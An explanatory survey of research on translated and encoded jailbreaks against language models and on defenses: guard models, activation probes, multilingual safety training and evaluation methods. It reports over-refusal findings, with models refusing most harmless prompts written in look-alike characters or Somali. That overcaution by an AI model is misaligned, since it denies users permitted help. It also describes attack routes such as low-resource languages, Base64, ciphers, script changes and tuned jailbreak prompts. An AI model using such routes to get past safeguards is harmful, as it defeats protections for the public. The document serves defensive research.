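# Defending Language Models Against Translated and Encoded Jailbreaks, and What the Defenses Cost

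## Why translation and encoding get past safety training, and where a defense can act

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build chat assistants on these models and train them to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons and other harms. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from the model anyway. Some jailbreaks rely on elaborate role-play or argument, but others change only the form of the request. A cross-lingual jailbreak puts the harmful request in a language that the model's safeguards handle badly, often a low-resource language, which has little digital text and few labelled examples to train models on, such as Zulu or Somali. An encoded jailbreak disguises the request or its answer with a cipher, altered spelling or an encoding such as Base64 (a standard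 way of writing computer data as plain characters). A defense has to block these attacks without turning away the many people who write in Somali or paste Base64 for innocent reasons.

### Safety training and mismatched generalization

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes many languages, computer code and odd formats. Developers then train it on a far smaller set of examples to follow instructions. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate written examples of good answers, including refusals. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare answers and makes the kind they prefer more likely. Both methods adjust the model's internal numbers until it behaves well on the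 examples, without adding an explicit rule against, say, helping with fraud. Developers hope this behavior carries over to requests that were not among the examples.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, used the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where safety training does not carry over to inputs the model can understand. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model gains abilities that safety training does not cover. When a harmful request relies on one of those abilities, the model follows it instead of refusing. Their clearest example was Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions written in it, but the more capable GPT-4 could, and with fewer safeguards. A better model can therefore be easier to jailbreak in this way, and Wei and colleagues argued that more data and larger models alone would not solve the problem.

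This was a hypothesis, since outsiders could not inspect how the commercial models had learned to refuse. Later work supports it. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) reports finding no prompts with deliberately broken-up words in three safety-training datasets.

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, ran a more direct test. They rewrote test questions by a fixed, reversible rule that kept the meaning, and helped the models to work with the rewritten text. They then measured the effect on usefulness (mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions) and on safety, using 100 items per test. Gemini 3 Flash lost at most 7.3 percentage points on any of the three usefulness tests, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. For Claude 4 Sonnet the rate rose from 0% to 12.0%, so the mismatch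 varies widely between systems. GPT-4.1 mini, tested without any help in reading the rewritten text, answered no question correctly and gave no harmful answers. Being unable to read the rewritten text protects a model only until it becomes able to read it.

### The early history in other languages

The best-known early measurement of the language gap comes from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Its test set, MultiJail, contains 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. The paper called a language high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. In English, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the prompts. In the high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), the average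 was 4.34% for ChatGPT and 3.60% for GPT-4. In the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), it was about three times as high, at 14.92% and 10.16%.

Deng and colleagues also drew a distinction that still matters to defenders, between unintentional and intentional cases. The figures above are for the unintentional case, in which a Bengali speaker, for example, asks a question in her own language and receives an answer that an English speaker would not. In the intentional case, someone picks a language because the model's safeguards are weak in it and adds a ready-made jailbreak instruction. Unsafe answers then averaged 80.92% for ChatGPT and 40.71% for GPT-4 across the nine languages, and how well-resourced a language was no longer made much difference. Even without the added instruction, 44.76% of the prompts drew an unsafe answer from ChatGPT in at least one of the nine languages,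 so an average per language understates what a determined person can get by trying several.

Other early tests found wider gaps. A literature review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), cites an attack success rate of 79% against GPT-4 for prompts in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. These results are dated because OpenAI has long since replaced the models tested. Later models differ widely. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that four models with downloadable weights refused between 5% and 60% of harmful prompts in Somali.

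### Why a language is not just another code

Translation and encoding exploit the same mismatch but call for different defenses. Languages are finite in number, and people depend on them. A developer can list the languages it means to serve, hire speakers and test each one, but few had reported doing so by 2025. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at 24 highly ranked models with published system reports. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Safety training in English does not reliably protect other languages either. According to the research they survey, training a model not to produce toxic text in one language tends to carry over to others, but refusal training does not.

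Codes, unlike languages, can't be fully listed. Reassigning the 26 letters of the English alphabet allows about 4 × 10²⁶ different ciphers, and anyone can easily invent a new scheme. Few people need codes in ordinary conversation, so a service can be much stricter with an unfamiliar cipher than with Somali, where a blanket refusal would shut out a whole population. The line between codes and languages is blurry, though. Yong and colleagues point out that many Arabic speakers type Arabic in Latin letters online, and that bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence. A filter for strange spelling may well flag both kinds of writing.

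There is also evidence that the two failures arise differently inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, its internal values. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, averaged these values over harmful prompts (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N) in ten high-resource languages. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction

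v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

and any new prompt x, with internal values h(x), then gets a harmfulness score s(x) = h(x) · v. Across three models, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, yet the score still told harmful prompts from harmless ones in most of the low-resource languages. It had merely shifted downward, so fewer harmful prompts reached the range in which the model refuses. In these cases information about the harm is present, but it does not lead to a refusal.

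This does not hold for some low-resource languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found the same pattern across most of 18 languages, but in Yoruba and Zulu the harm signal fell toward chance in the later layers. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports that one model, Qwen2.5-14B, complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. In the last three languages, its internal values for harmful and harmless prompts largely overlapped.

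Aziz and colleagues also tested Yoruba, and their results may differ from Ivanova's partly because of method. Ivanova measured the distance between two whole clusters, but clusters that overlap heavily can still be separated along one well-chosen direction. Most likely, recalibration can repair much of the gap in many languages, while the least-resourced ones may need new training data.

Under a cipher, the model's internal harm signal seems to come too late to trigger refusal. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, located a component in the middle layers of three small models that helps to trigger refusal. When he enciphered harmful requests with a substitution cipher, the harm signal fell by 88% in Phi-4-mini and 70% in Gemma-2-2B. At the component's layer, the enciphered requests looked much like harmless ones. In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose again only in later layers, after the component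 had acted. When Frank copied the component's values from the plain-text run into the enciphered run, Phi-4-mini refused 58 of 120 requests instead of none, by an automatic count. The same step changed nothing in Qwen3-8B, which seldom refused the plain-text requests either. These tests covered one cipher and three small models, so the finding may not apply to encodings in general.

### Four points at which a defense can act

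Suppose someone asks a chat service, in Somali or in a cipher, for a message that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords. The operator can stop the attempt at four points.

The earliest point at which a defense can act is the model's own training. Multilingual training data can teach a model to refuse harmful requests in a language such as Somali without outside help. This works less well against codes, because no training set can include every code that someone might invent.

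The next place a defense can act is the prompt. The operator can pass it, perhaps after translating or decoding it, to a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. This check can stop a request before it reaches the main model. But Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a filter cannot flag text it cannot decode, even though the stronger model behind it may read that text easily. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

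A third place a defense can look is the model's internal values as it runs. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these values, so it can use whatever meaning the protected model has already extracted from the Somali. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals. Frank's results suggest that a probe on the early layers alone could miss an enciphered request.

Probes combine well with other checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a defense system for Anthropic's models, reports that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Fewer harmful requests get past both checks when their errors are independent. If each check misses 20% of harmful requests and the misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%.

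An operator can change the internal values as well as read them. Aziz and colleagues pushed a prompt's values along the harmful direction when their classifier flagged it, and removed that direction otherwise. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each of six low-resource languages, average refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless prompts rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

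The last place a defense can act is on the model's answer. If the fraudulent message comes out in readable English, a classifier that checks the answer as it is generated can cut it off, no matter how strange the request looked. But the user may have asked for the answer to be encoded too, which is one reason to use an exchange classifier, a check that evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

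### The basic measures

Testing any of these defenses requires both harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a test uses 100 of each. Service A's guard model flags 70 of the harmful prompts, and the service refuses whatever the guard flags. Of the 30 that get through, the model refuses 10, gives incoherent or irrelevant answers to 5, and gives harmful answers to 15. The guard also flags 5 of the harmless prompts, and the model refuses 3 more. Service B flags and refuses all 200 prompts.

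| Measure | What it counts | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer | 15 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Over-refusal rate | Harmless prompts that the service refuses | 8 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Recall | Harmful prompts that the guard model flags | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False positive rate | Harmless prompts that the guard model flags | 5 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

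Recall and the false positive rate describe a classifier, while attack success and over-refusal describe the service a user sees. The 5 incoherent answers are deflections, which neither refuse nor comply, and researchers count them differently. Deng and colleagues put deflections in a separate class and counted only unsafe answers as successful attacks. Ifebi and colleagues automatically removed some incoherent answers, then counted every remaining answer that was not a refusal as a success. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers used the same rule for counting successes.

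Because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a 5% false positive rate can make most of a guard's alarms false. Given a million harmless prompts and a thousand harmful ones, Service A's guard would flag 50,000 harmless prompts and 700 harmful ones, so nearly 99% of its alarms would be false. This is why *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares classifiers only after setting each to refuse no more than 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats.

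Attack success rate covers only harmful prompts, so it can't distinguish a service that recognizes harm from one that refuses everything. Service B therefore scores a perfect 0% even though it is useless. Real models come close to refusing everything when text is encoded. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, both in plain text and in look-alike characters. The paper defines the harm gap as the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.82. In look-alike characters, it refused 99% of both, so the gap was zero.

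In a separate run, presenting plain text as if it were encoded raised that model's refusals of harmless prompts from 10% to 83%, so the characters themselves were not the main cause of the refusals. The four models looked nearly the same on the disguised harmful prompts, with refusal rates between 91% and 99%. Their refusal rates on the disguised harmless prompts ranged from 30% to 99%, a difference that testing only harmful prompts would have missed.

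## Measuring the gap in each language

To find out whether a model is less safe in a language such as Somali than in English, a tester chooses the languages, obtains the same harmful requests in each, runs the model on them, labels its answers and compares the results with those for English. A mistake at any step can produce a false gap or hide a real one.

### Choosing the languages

Researchers usually group languages by how much training text exists for them and test a few from each group. The groups are rough. Shin and Hwang (2026) treat Korean as a low-resource language in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) call it medium-resource in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, and Ifebi and colleagues put it in the second-highest of four tiers.

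Averages over a group of languages can also mislead, so anyone who needs to know about one language has to test it directly. Ifebi and colleagues placed Swahili in their third tier, yet Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B failed to refuse 96% and 95% of the harmful prompts translated into it. In the lowest tier, the same models averaged only about 55% and 35%.

### Obtaining the prompts

Machine translation is the cheapest source of prompts, but its errors can change whether a prompt is harmful. If a harmful request becomes harmless in translation, the model answers it helpfully and the tester wrongly records a safety failure. Human checkers reading machine translations for the *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) found errors that affected whether a response was safe. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset for African languages, annotators checked whether machine translation had changed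 a prompt's intent from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

Native translators make mistakes too. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate 945 translations from MultiJail, the test set that native speakers translated for Deng and colleagues. The raters found notable problems in 11% and judged 40 poor or unintelligible. One changed hot-wiring a car to warming a car. Still, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in another language than expected. Bad translations distort results for single prompts much more than they distort averages.

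A correct translation can still sound foreign. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages. They concluded that literal translation is insufficient and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. For example, English names left in a translated prompt make it a mixture of languages. But the more freely testers rewrite a prompt, the less closely it matches the English original.

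Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, directly compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions reworded by native speakers. For their dataset, LoDNA, they machine-translated an English collection of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then reworded them the way people in their communities would ask them.

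The researchers considered automatic judges unreliable in these languages, so they measured the models' internal values instead of attack success. They computed a harm direction much as Aziz and colleagues did, but without scaling it to length one, for English (r_en) and for each other language ℓ (r_ℓ). They then calculated how much of the English signal remained:

retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%.

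The retained share would be 100% if harmful prompts in Twi shifted the values along the English direction as far as harmful English prompts do, and zero if they didn't shift them along it at all. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs, and six of the results for literal prompts were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B, at 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localized ones. Localizing the prompts changed the share by at most 3.2 percentage points, raising it in some pairs and lowering it in others. The models gave a set of standard refusal phrases an average probability of 1.05% after literal prompts and 1.15% after localized ones.

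In this test, switching from English to another language mattered far more than localizing the wording. But the localization was sometimes slight, and one Swahili pair differs only in the word for "fake". The size of the gap is also uncertain. The harmless prompts came from different datasets than the harmful ones, so r_ℓ partly reflects differences in topic and style. Hausa had some of the weakest internal signals but the highest refusal probability, 3.57% for literal prompts compared with about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. A list of fixed phrases also misses refusals that are worded differently or written in the wrong language. For example, Qwen2.5-7B answered some Twi prompts in French.

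### Running the model and labelling its answers

The same settings can affect languages unequally. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Khalid Yusuf Dahir limited every answer to 512 tokens, the pieces a model splits text into. The models used about 1.09 tokens per English word in his prompts but 2.20 to 2.51 per Somali word. At those rates, the limit allows about 470 words of English but only 200 to 230 of Somali, so it is more likely to cut off a harmful passage late in a Somali answer.

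Results also vary by chance, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Zhang and colleagues ran every prompt ten times. In their simulations, the true pattern of differences accounted for 24% of the variation in results after one run and 73% after ten. Answers varied more from run to run in low-resource languages, so a single run is least reliable in those languages, where testers most need a clear result.

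The way answers are labeled can change the conclusion. Dahir gave four models 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali, and labeled each answer as refused, complied or unclear (deflections, including answers in the wrong language).

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
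| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |

Llama's attack success rate in Somali is 93% if every answer that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack, but 12% if only compliance counts. Aya-23-8B refused far less often in Somali than in English, but it also complied less often. Of the 30 Somali answers labelled as compliance, only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma.

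To test whether the models could handle Somali at all, Dahir also gave them 50 harmless prompts. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, and the other three models answered between 0% and 2% helpfully. Aya refused 34%, although its developer does not list Somali among the languages it supports. Most of the failures to refuse harmful prompts therefore reflect poor Somali as well as poor safety training. A later model that writes better Somali could still give harmful answers where these models gave unclear ones.

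### Comparing with English

Because each Somali prompt has an English twin, a tester can compare them pair by pair. Pairs with the same result in both languages say nothing about which language is safer, so McNemar's test looks only at the rest. Gemma refused 40 prompts in English only and none in Somali only. If language made no difference, each of these 40 pairs would be as likely to fall one way as the other, and the chance of so lopsided a split would be

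2 × (1/2)⁴⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹².

Gemma had the smallest gap of the four models, at 40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 50). Even the low end of that interval is well above zero, so chance does not explain any of the four gaps.

Dahir took his English prompts from two widely used public test sets that may have been in the models' training data, while the Somali versions almost certainly were not. Some of the gap may therefore come from the models' earlier exposure to the English wording, and a statistical test can't correct such a bias in the English baseline.

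### What different alterations reveal

People do not always write a language in its standard form. Ifebi and colleagues altered 385 harmful prompts, each with a matched harmless version, in four ways across 18 languages: plain translation, mixing two languages in one sentence, writing a language in another script, and translating back and forth several times. With the harmless versions, this made 55,440 prompts.

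With plain translation, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B followed the usual pattern, rising from about 8% in the top tier of languages to more than 70% in the lower two. Repeated translation raised the rate further in some middle-tier languages. For Korean on Aya-Expanse-8B, it rose from 14% to 51%. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the rewording makes harm harder for the model to detect. Repeated translation can also make a request harmless, and their count would then record a reasonable answer as a successful attack.

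The success of mixed-language prompts depended less on a language's resource level. They worked fairly well in every tier, and in Yoruba they succeeded 62% of the time on Aya and 82% on Llama. A defense that identifies a prompt's language and then applies the matching filter could easily miss them.

Changing the script had the largest effect. Jailbreaks written in Latin letters succeeded on Llama 99% of the time in Korean and 97% in Chinese, though both languages are well-resourced and usually safe in their own scripts. A test of Korean or Hindi needs to cover both scripts, since many people type these languages in Latin letters.

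The opposite result for languages already written in Latin letters is harder to believe. In Yoruba, Qwen's rate was 75% after plain translation and 0% after conversion to Latin script, even though the conversion should have changed little beyond the accents. Ifebi and colleagues interpret the drop as stronger refusal, but a fault in the conversion or the labelling seems at least as likely.

The coherence check behind all these rates covered an answer's language, length and characters, but not whether it was on topic. In Dahir's control, 88% of Qwen's replies to harmless prompts were mainly in Somali and none were on topic, so fluent-looking nonsense could pass such a check. The rates near 100% in the lowest tier are best read as showing only that the models rarely refused.

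### When English is the less safe language

Some models fail most often in English. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers to the MultiJail prompts in ten languages from 16 commercial models, each run at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. English had the highest rate of harmful answers in 22 of them, made up of all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Because a model behaves much the same across settings, the count by model is more informative, and English had the highest rate in six of the 16 models.

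The difference is large for Grok, which gave harmful answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. DeepSeek's reversal involves few answers because its overall rate of harmful answers was only about 3%. The researchers checked whether Grok only seemed safer in other languages because it failed to understand them. 2.2% of its answers showed that it had not understood the prompt. After the researchers corrected for this, Grok's rate of harmful answers was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in each low-resource language.

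To separate the causes of a failure, they fitted a model of the kind that examiners use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. For model j, prompt i and language L,

P(safe answer) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]),

where σ turns any number into a probability and αᵢ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The first bracket holds the model's general safety, θ, and its adjustment for the language, δ. The second holds the prompt's difficulty in English, β, the language's general difficulty, γ, and the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language, τ. Grok's non-reasoning versions had low general safety and mostly did slightly better outside English. The extra difficulty τ was highest for physical harms such as theft and weapons, so a developer can use it to find prompts that need a better translation or more training examples.

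The reversal also appeared in 22 configurations on a second test set, XSafety. But eight Grok configurations no longer showed it and eight GPT configurations newly did, so which models are least safe in English depends partly on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. Their results conflict less with Dahir's than they seem to, because they counted harmful answers from commercial models, while his largest gaps were in refusals by small models.

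The gap also depends on the kind of attack. Atil and colleagues tested six models in ten languages with plain harmful requests and two published jailbreak methods. One method rewrites the request as a logical formula, and the other surrounds it with instructions and text tuned to prevent a refusal. The table compares English with Telugu on 200 prompts.

| Unsafe answers, English / Telugu (%) | Plain request | Logical formula | Tuned prompt |
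|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 / 4.0 | 61.0 / 54.5 | 15.0 / 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 / 2.5 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 / 47.5 | 80.0 / 19.0 | 99.0 / 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 / 35.5 | 59.5 / 27.5 | 99.5 / 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 / 50.0 | 74.0 / 40.0 | 94.5 / 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 / 49.5 | 66.5 / 27.0 | 47.5 / 81.5 |

Atil and colleagues ranked the languages by safety across all six models. English was the safest for plain requests and the least safe for logical formulas, while Telugu was the third least safe for plain requests and the safest under both attacks. They suggest that a model has to understand an elaborate attack for it to work, and that models understand English best. But under the tuned prompt, English remained safer than Telugu in three of the six models, including both commercial ones. Atil and colleagues also left incoherent answers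 out of the unsafe rate, so Telugu may appear safer partly because the models were confused.

The two defenses tested were just as uneven across languages. One, an instruction to the model to check its own answer, cut GPT-4o's unsafe answers to requests written as logical formulas by 67% in English and 94% in German. On plain requests to Qwen2.5-7B, the same instruction lowered the rate of unsafe answers in Telugu from 47.5% to 36.0% but raised it in English from 11.5% to 27.5%.

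The other defense was a small classifier that flags unsafe answers, trained only on Qwen2.5-7B's replies to plain requests. It worked well on answers to both attacks. On the other models' replies to plain requests, its best version caught 89% of the unsafe answers, but 45% of its alarms were false. That share is high partly because unsafe answers to plain requests are rarer, so false alarms make up more of the total even if the classifier works equally well.

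### How far to trust the automatic judge

Few projects can pay native speakers to read thousands of answers, so most use a language model as the judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that did so and found that researchers tended to trust these judges too much and often relied on just one.

Shin and Hwang compared two guard models' judgments with human labels on answers to 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen3Guard agreed with the humans on 100% of the answers in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. The other guard, built on Gemma 3, agreed with them less often in every language, from 88% in Korean to 64% in Swahili.

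Fifty prompts leave wide margins. For an observed share p among n items, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The interval for Swahili, with p = 0.70 and n = 50, runs from 56% to 81%. The interval for Korean runs from 93% to 100%, so the difference between the two languages is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Bengali interval, 74% to 93%, overlaps the Swahili one, so 50 prompts are too few to rank those two with confidence.

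The cause of the Swahili disagreement is less clear, because the human annotators read Korean translations made by GPT-5 instead of the original answers. A translation can make garbled text look fluent or make a dangerous detail vague, so the 30% disagreement combines the guard's errors with the translator's. Only the Korean figure compares the guard's judgments with those of people who could read the original answers.

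Errors of this size can hide the effect under study. The Gemma-based guard labelled 55.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's Swahili answers unsafe, while Qwen3Guard labelled 14.7% unsafe. Suppose the guards were wrong on exactly 36% and 30% of these answers, respectively, as in the small comparison. The true unsafe rate could then be anywhere from about 20% to 92% based on the first result, and from about 15% to 45% based on the second. Together, the results would leave a range of about 20% to 45%, which is too wide to tell whether most defenses had helped.

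Other checks are more encouraging. Many report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the judge's safe-or-unsafe labels reached a kappa of 0.84 with native speakers in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026), which used 18 bilingual annotators and four labels, including one for ambiguous answers, found an average kappa of 0.63 across languages. Finer labels leave more room for disagreement, so these figures do not show that one judge is better than the other.

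Zhang and colleagues found perfect agreement in Swahili, Korean and Arabic on 30 answers per language, but a kappa of only 0.73 in Chinese and Bengali. Native speakers read the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the evaluators used Google Translate for the other languages. Kappa averaged about 0.75 in the three languages with native readers and 0.91 in the six other non-English languages. With 30 answers, one or two labels can change kappa a lot, but the pattern suggests that people who read translations may miss doubtful cases.

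High agreement can also mean that the answers were easy to label. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge, a version of Claude Sonnet, matched Dahir's labels on all 74 answers he compared. He attributes this to formulaic refusals and obvious gibberish, and notes that he had also translated the prompts and could see the judge's labels. The judge declined to label another 34 of the 800 answers, 22 of them Somali, so Dahir labelled those by hand.

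Researchers disagree about whether to translate answers into English before judging them. Ifebi and colleagues did so because their judge is less reliable in other languages, while Atil and colleagues found in early trials that judging the original was more accurate. A tester can judge both the original and the translation and check whether the conclusion is the same, as *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) did with every answer in its comparison of languages.

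Neither method replaces native readers. Vij and colleagues had people label the answers in each language and let the human label override the judge's. In several languages, they found answers that opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions, which a judge can misclassify as refusals. A tester needs about 320 human-labelled answers in each language to measure a judge's accuracy to within five percentage points when that accuracy is near 70%.

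## Training the model to refuse in more languages

If tests show that a model refuses too rarely in Somali, the most direct fix is more safety training in Somali. The training examples need to include harmless prompts with helpful answers as well as harmful prompts with refusals. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse almost anything in that language. Few languages have enough examples of either kind, so most developers who do this training have to create the data first.

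### Making multilingual safety data

Machine translation is the cheapest way to extend refusal training to more languages. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes an open multilingual model, gives an early example. The model's developers machine-translated published harmful prompts and gave them to a teacher model with an instruction about safety. The instruction led the teacher to write varied refusals, so nobody had to write them by hand in each language. The developers then trained Aya on the prompts and refusals without the instruction, so that Aya would refuse even when the instruction was absent.

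However, translated prompts keep the subject matter of the English originals. A translated prompt about an American extremist group may not teach a model to recognize a Somali group. Native speakers can supply local content, but *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) points out that recruiting them for such sensitive work is slow and costly.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, had language models write harmful prompts directly in each of 12 European languages. They gave the models a type of crime, a particular activity and a writing style, and generated more than 100,000 prompts per language. They kept only the prompts that two guard models both labeled unsafe. For each, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a refusal, and a copy of that model with its refusals disabled wrote a harmful answer. After more filtering,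 their dataset, RefusEU, had over 4,000 prompts per language, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. A manual audit of 1,200 examples found that every refusal was valid. But the crime categories and instructions were machine translations from Polish, so the prompts' topics are probably less local than their wording.

Another problem is that a well-trained language model often refuses to translate or rewrite harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues address this by removing the harmful words before translating.

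### How MSafeTemp builds prompts from templates

Their dataset, MSafeTemp, appeared in October 2026. The process starts with a harmful English prompt. The language model Gemma-4-31B finds the few words that make it harmful and replaces them with labeled slots. The table shows a made-up example, entirely in English for readability.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a message that persuades bank customers to send me their passwords. |
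| Template | Write a message that persuades GROUP to send me their ITEM. |
| New harmful version | Write a message that persuades online shoppers to send me their card numbers. |
| Localized harmful version | The same, but naming the users of a payment service popular in the target country. |
| Matched benign pair | Write a message that persuades my choir to send me their favorite songs. |

A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template makes sense on its own and keeps the original intent. Gemma then translates the text around the slots, and it refuses less often because the most harmful words are gone. GPT-OSS-120B checks the translation's meaning, language and slot positions, and Gemma repairs only the passages that fail. Gemma also writes two paraphrases, so each English prompt yields three templates in each language.

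Gemma next writes up to five harmful versions of each template directly in the target language. It rewrites the sentence to fit the new words, because just inserting them would often break the grammar in languages such as Zulu or Korean.

For the localized versions, Gemma first writes a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, organizations, events and sensitive concepts. GPT-OSS-120B accepts an entry only if it fits both the slot and the whole sentence. It rejects an entry that swaps the victim and the perpetrator, for example. Only 28% of the training templates had an entry that passed.

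Benign versions were also hard to make. GPT-OSS-120B rejected about 1% of the harmful versions but 48% of the benign candidates in the training data. In the separate evaluation data, about three-quarters of the rejected benign candidates were still unsafe. Changing a few words often isn't enough to make a harmful request harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues measure over-refusal only on prompts that a model can answer in full. For training, they use borderline prompts, where a good answer helps but leaves out some dangerous detail.

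The process turned 2,500 English prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. About 1.47 million of these form the training set. They all come from 2,000 of the English prompts, so the training set contains far fewer distinct scenarios than prompts. The versions of the other 500 form a test set, so no model trains on a translation of a test prompt. A second test set applies the same process to 200 direct requests from HarmBench, another public dataset, in 60 languages.

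Native or fluent speakers of 11 languages made 600 judgments of the results. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. They often felt that a softened or fictional version was still harmful. As a result, a test that uses the benign prompts may count a sensible refusal as an error, and training on them may teach a model to answer requests that some speakers would want it to refuse.

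The localized prompts succeeded less often than generic translations against five of seven leading models on HarmBench, but they exposed different failures. When Neuwinger and colleagues held the wording fixed, only 40% to 45% of the harmful requests that succeeded in at least one form succeeded in both. In one German example, Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic versions of a request to encourage harassment but complied when the request named a real extremist movement. Local names are therefore more useful for covering additional cases than for strengthening each attack.

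### Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each example answer, one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimizes

L_SFT = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The examples show the model what to write but not what to avoid. If many of them are refusals, the model may start refusing harmless prompts that look similar.

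Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It minimizes

L_DPO = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, β is a positive constant that scales the comparison, and σ turns the result into a probability. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. The preferred answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal. DPO can also correct over-refusal directly, by training on harmless prompts for which a helpful answer is preferred and a needless refusal is rejected.

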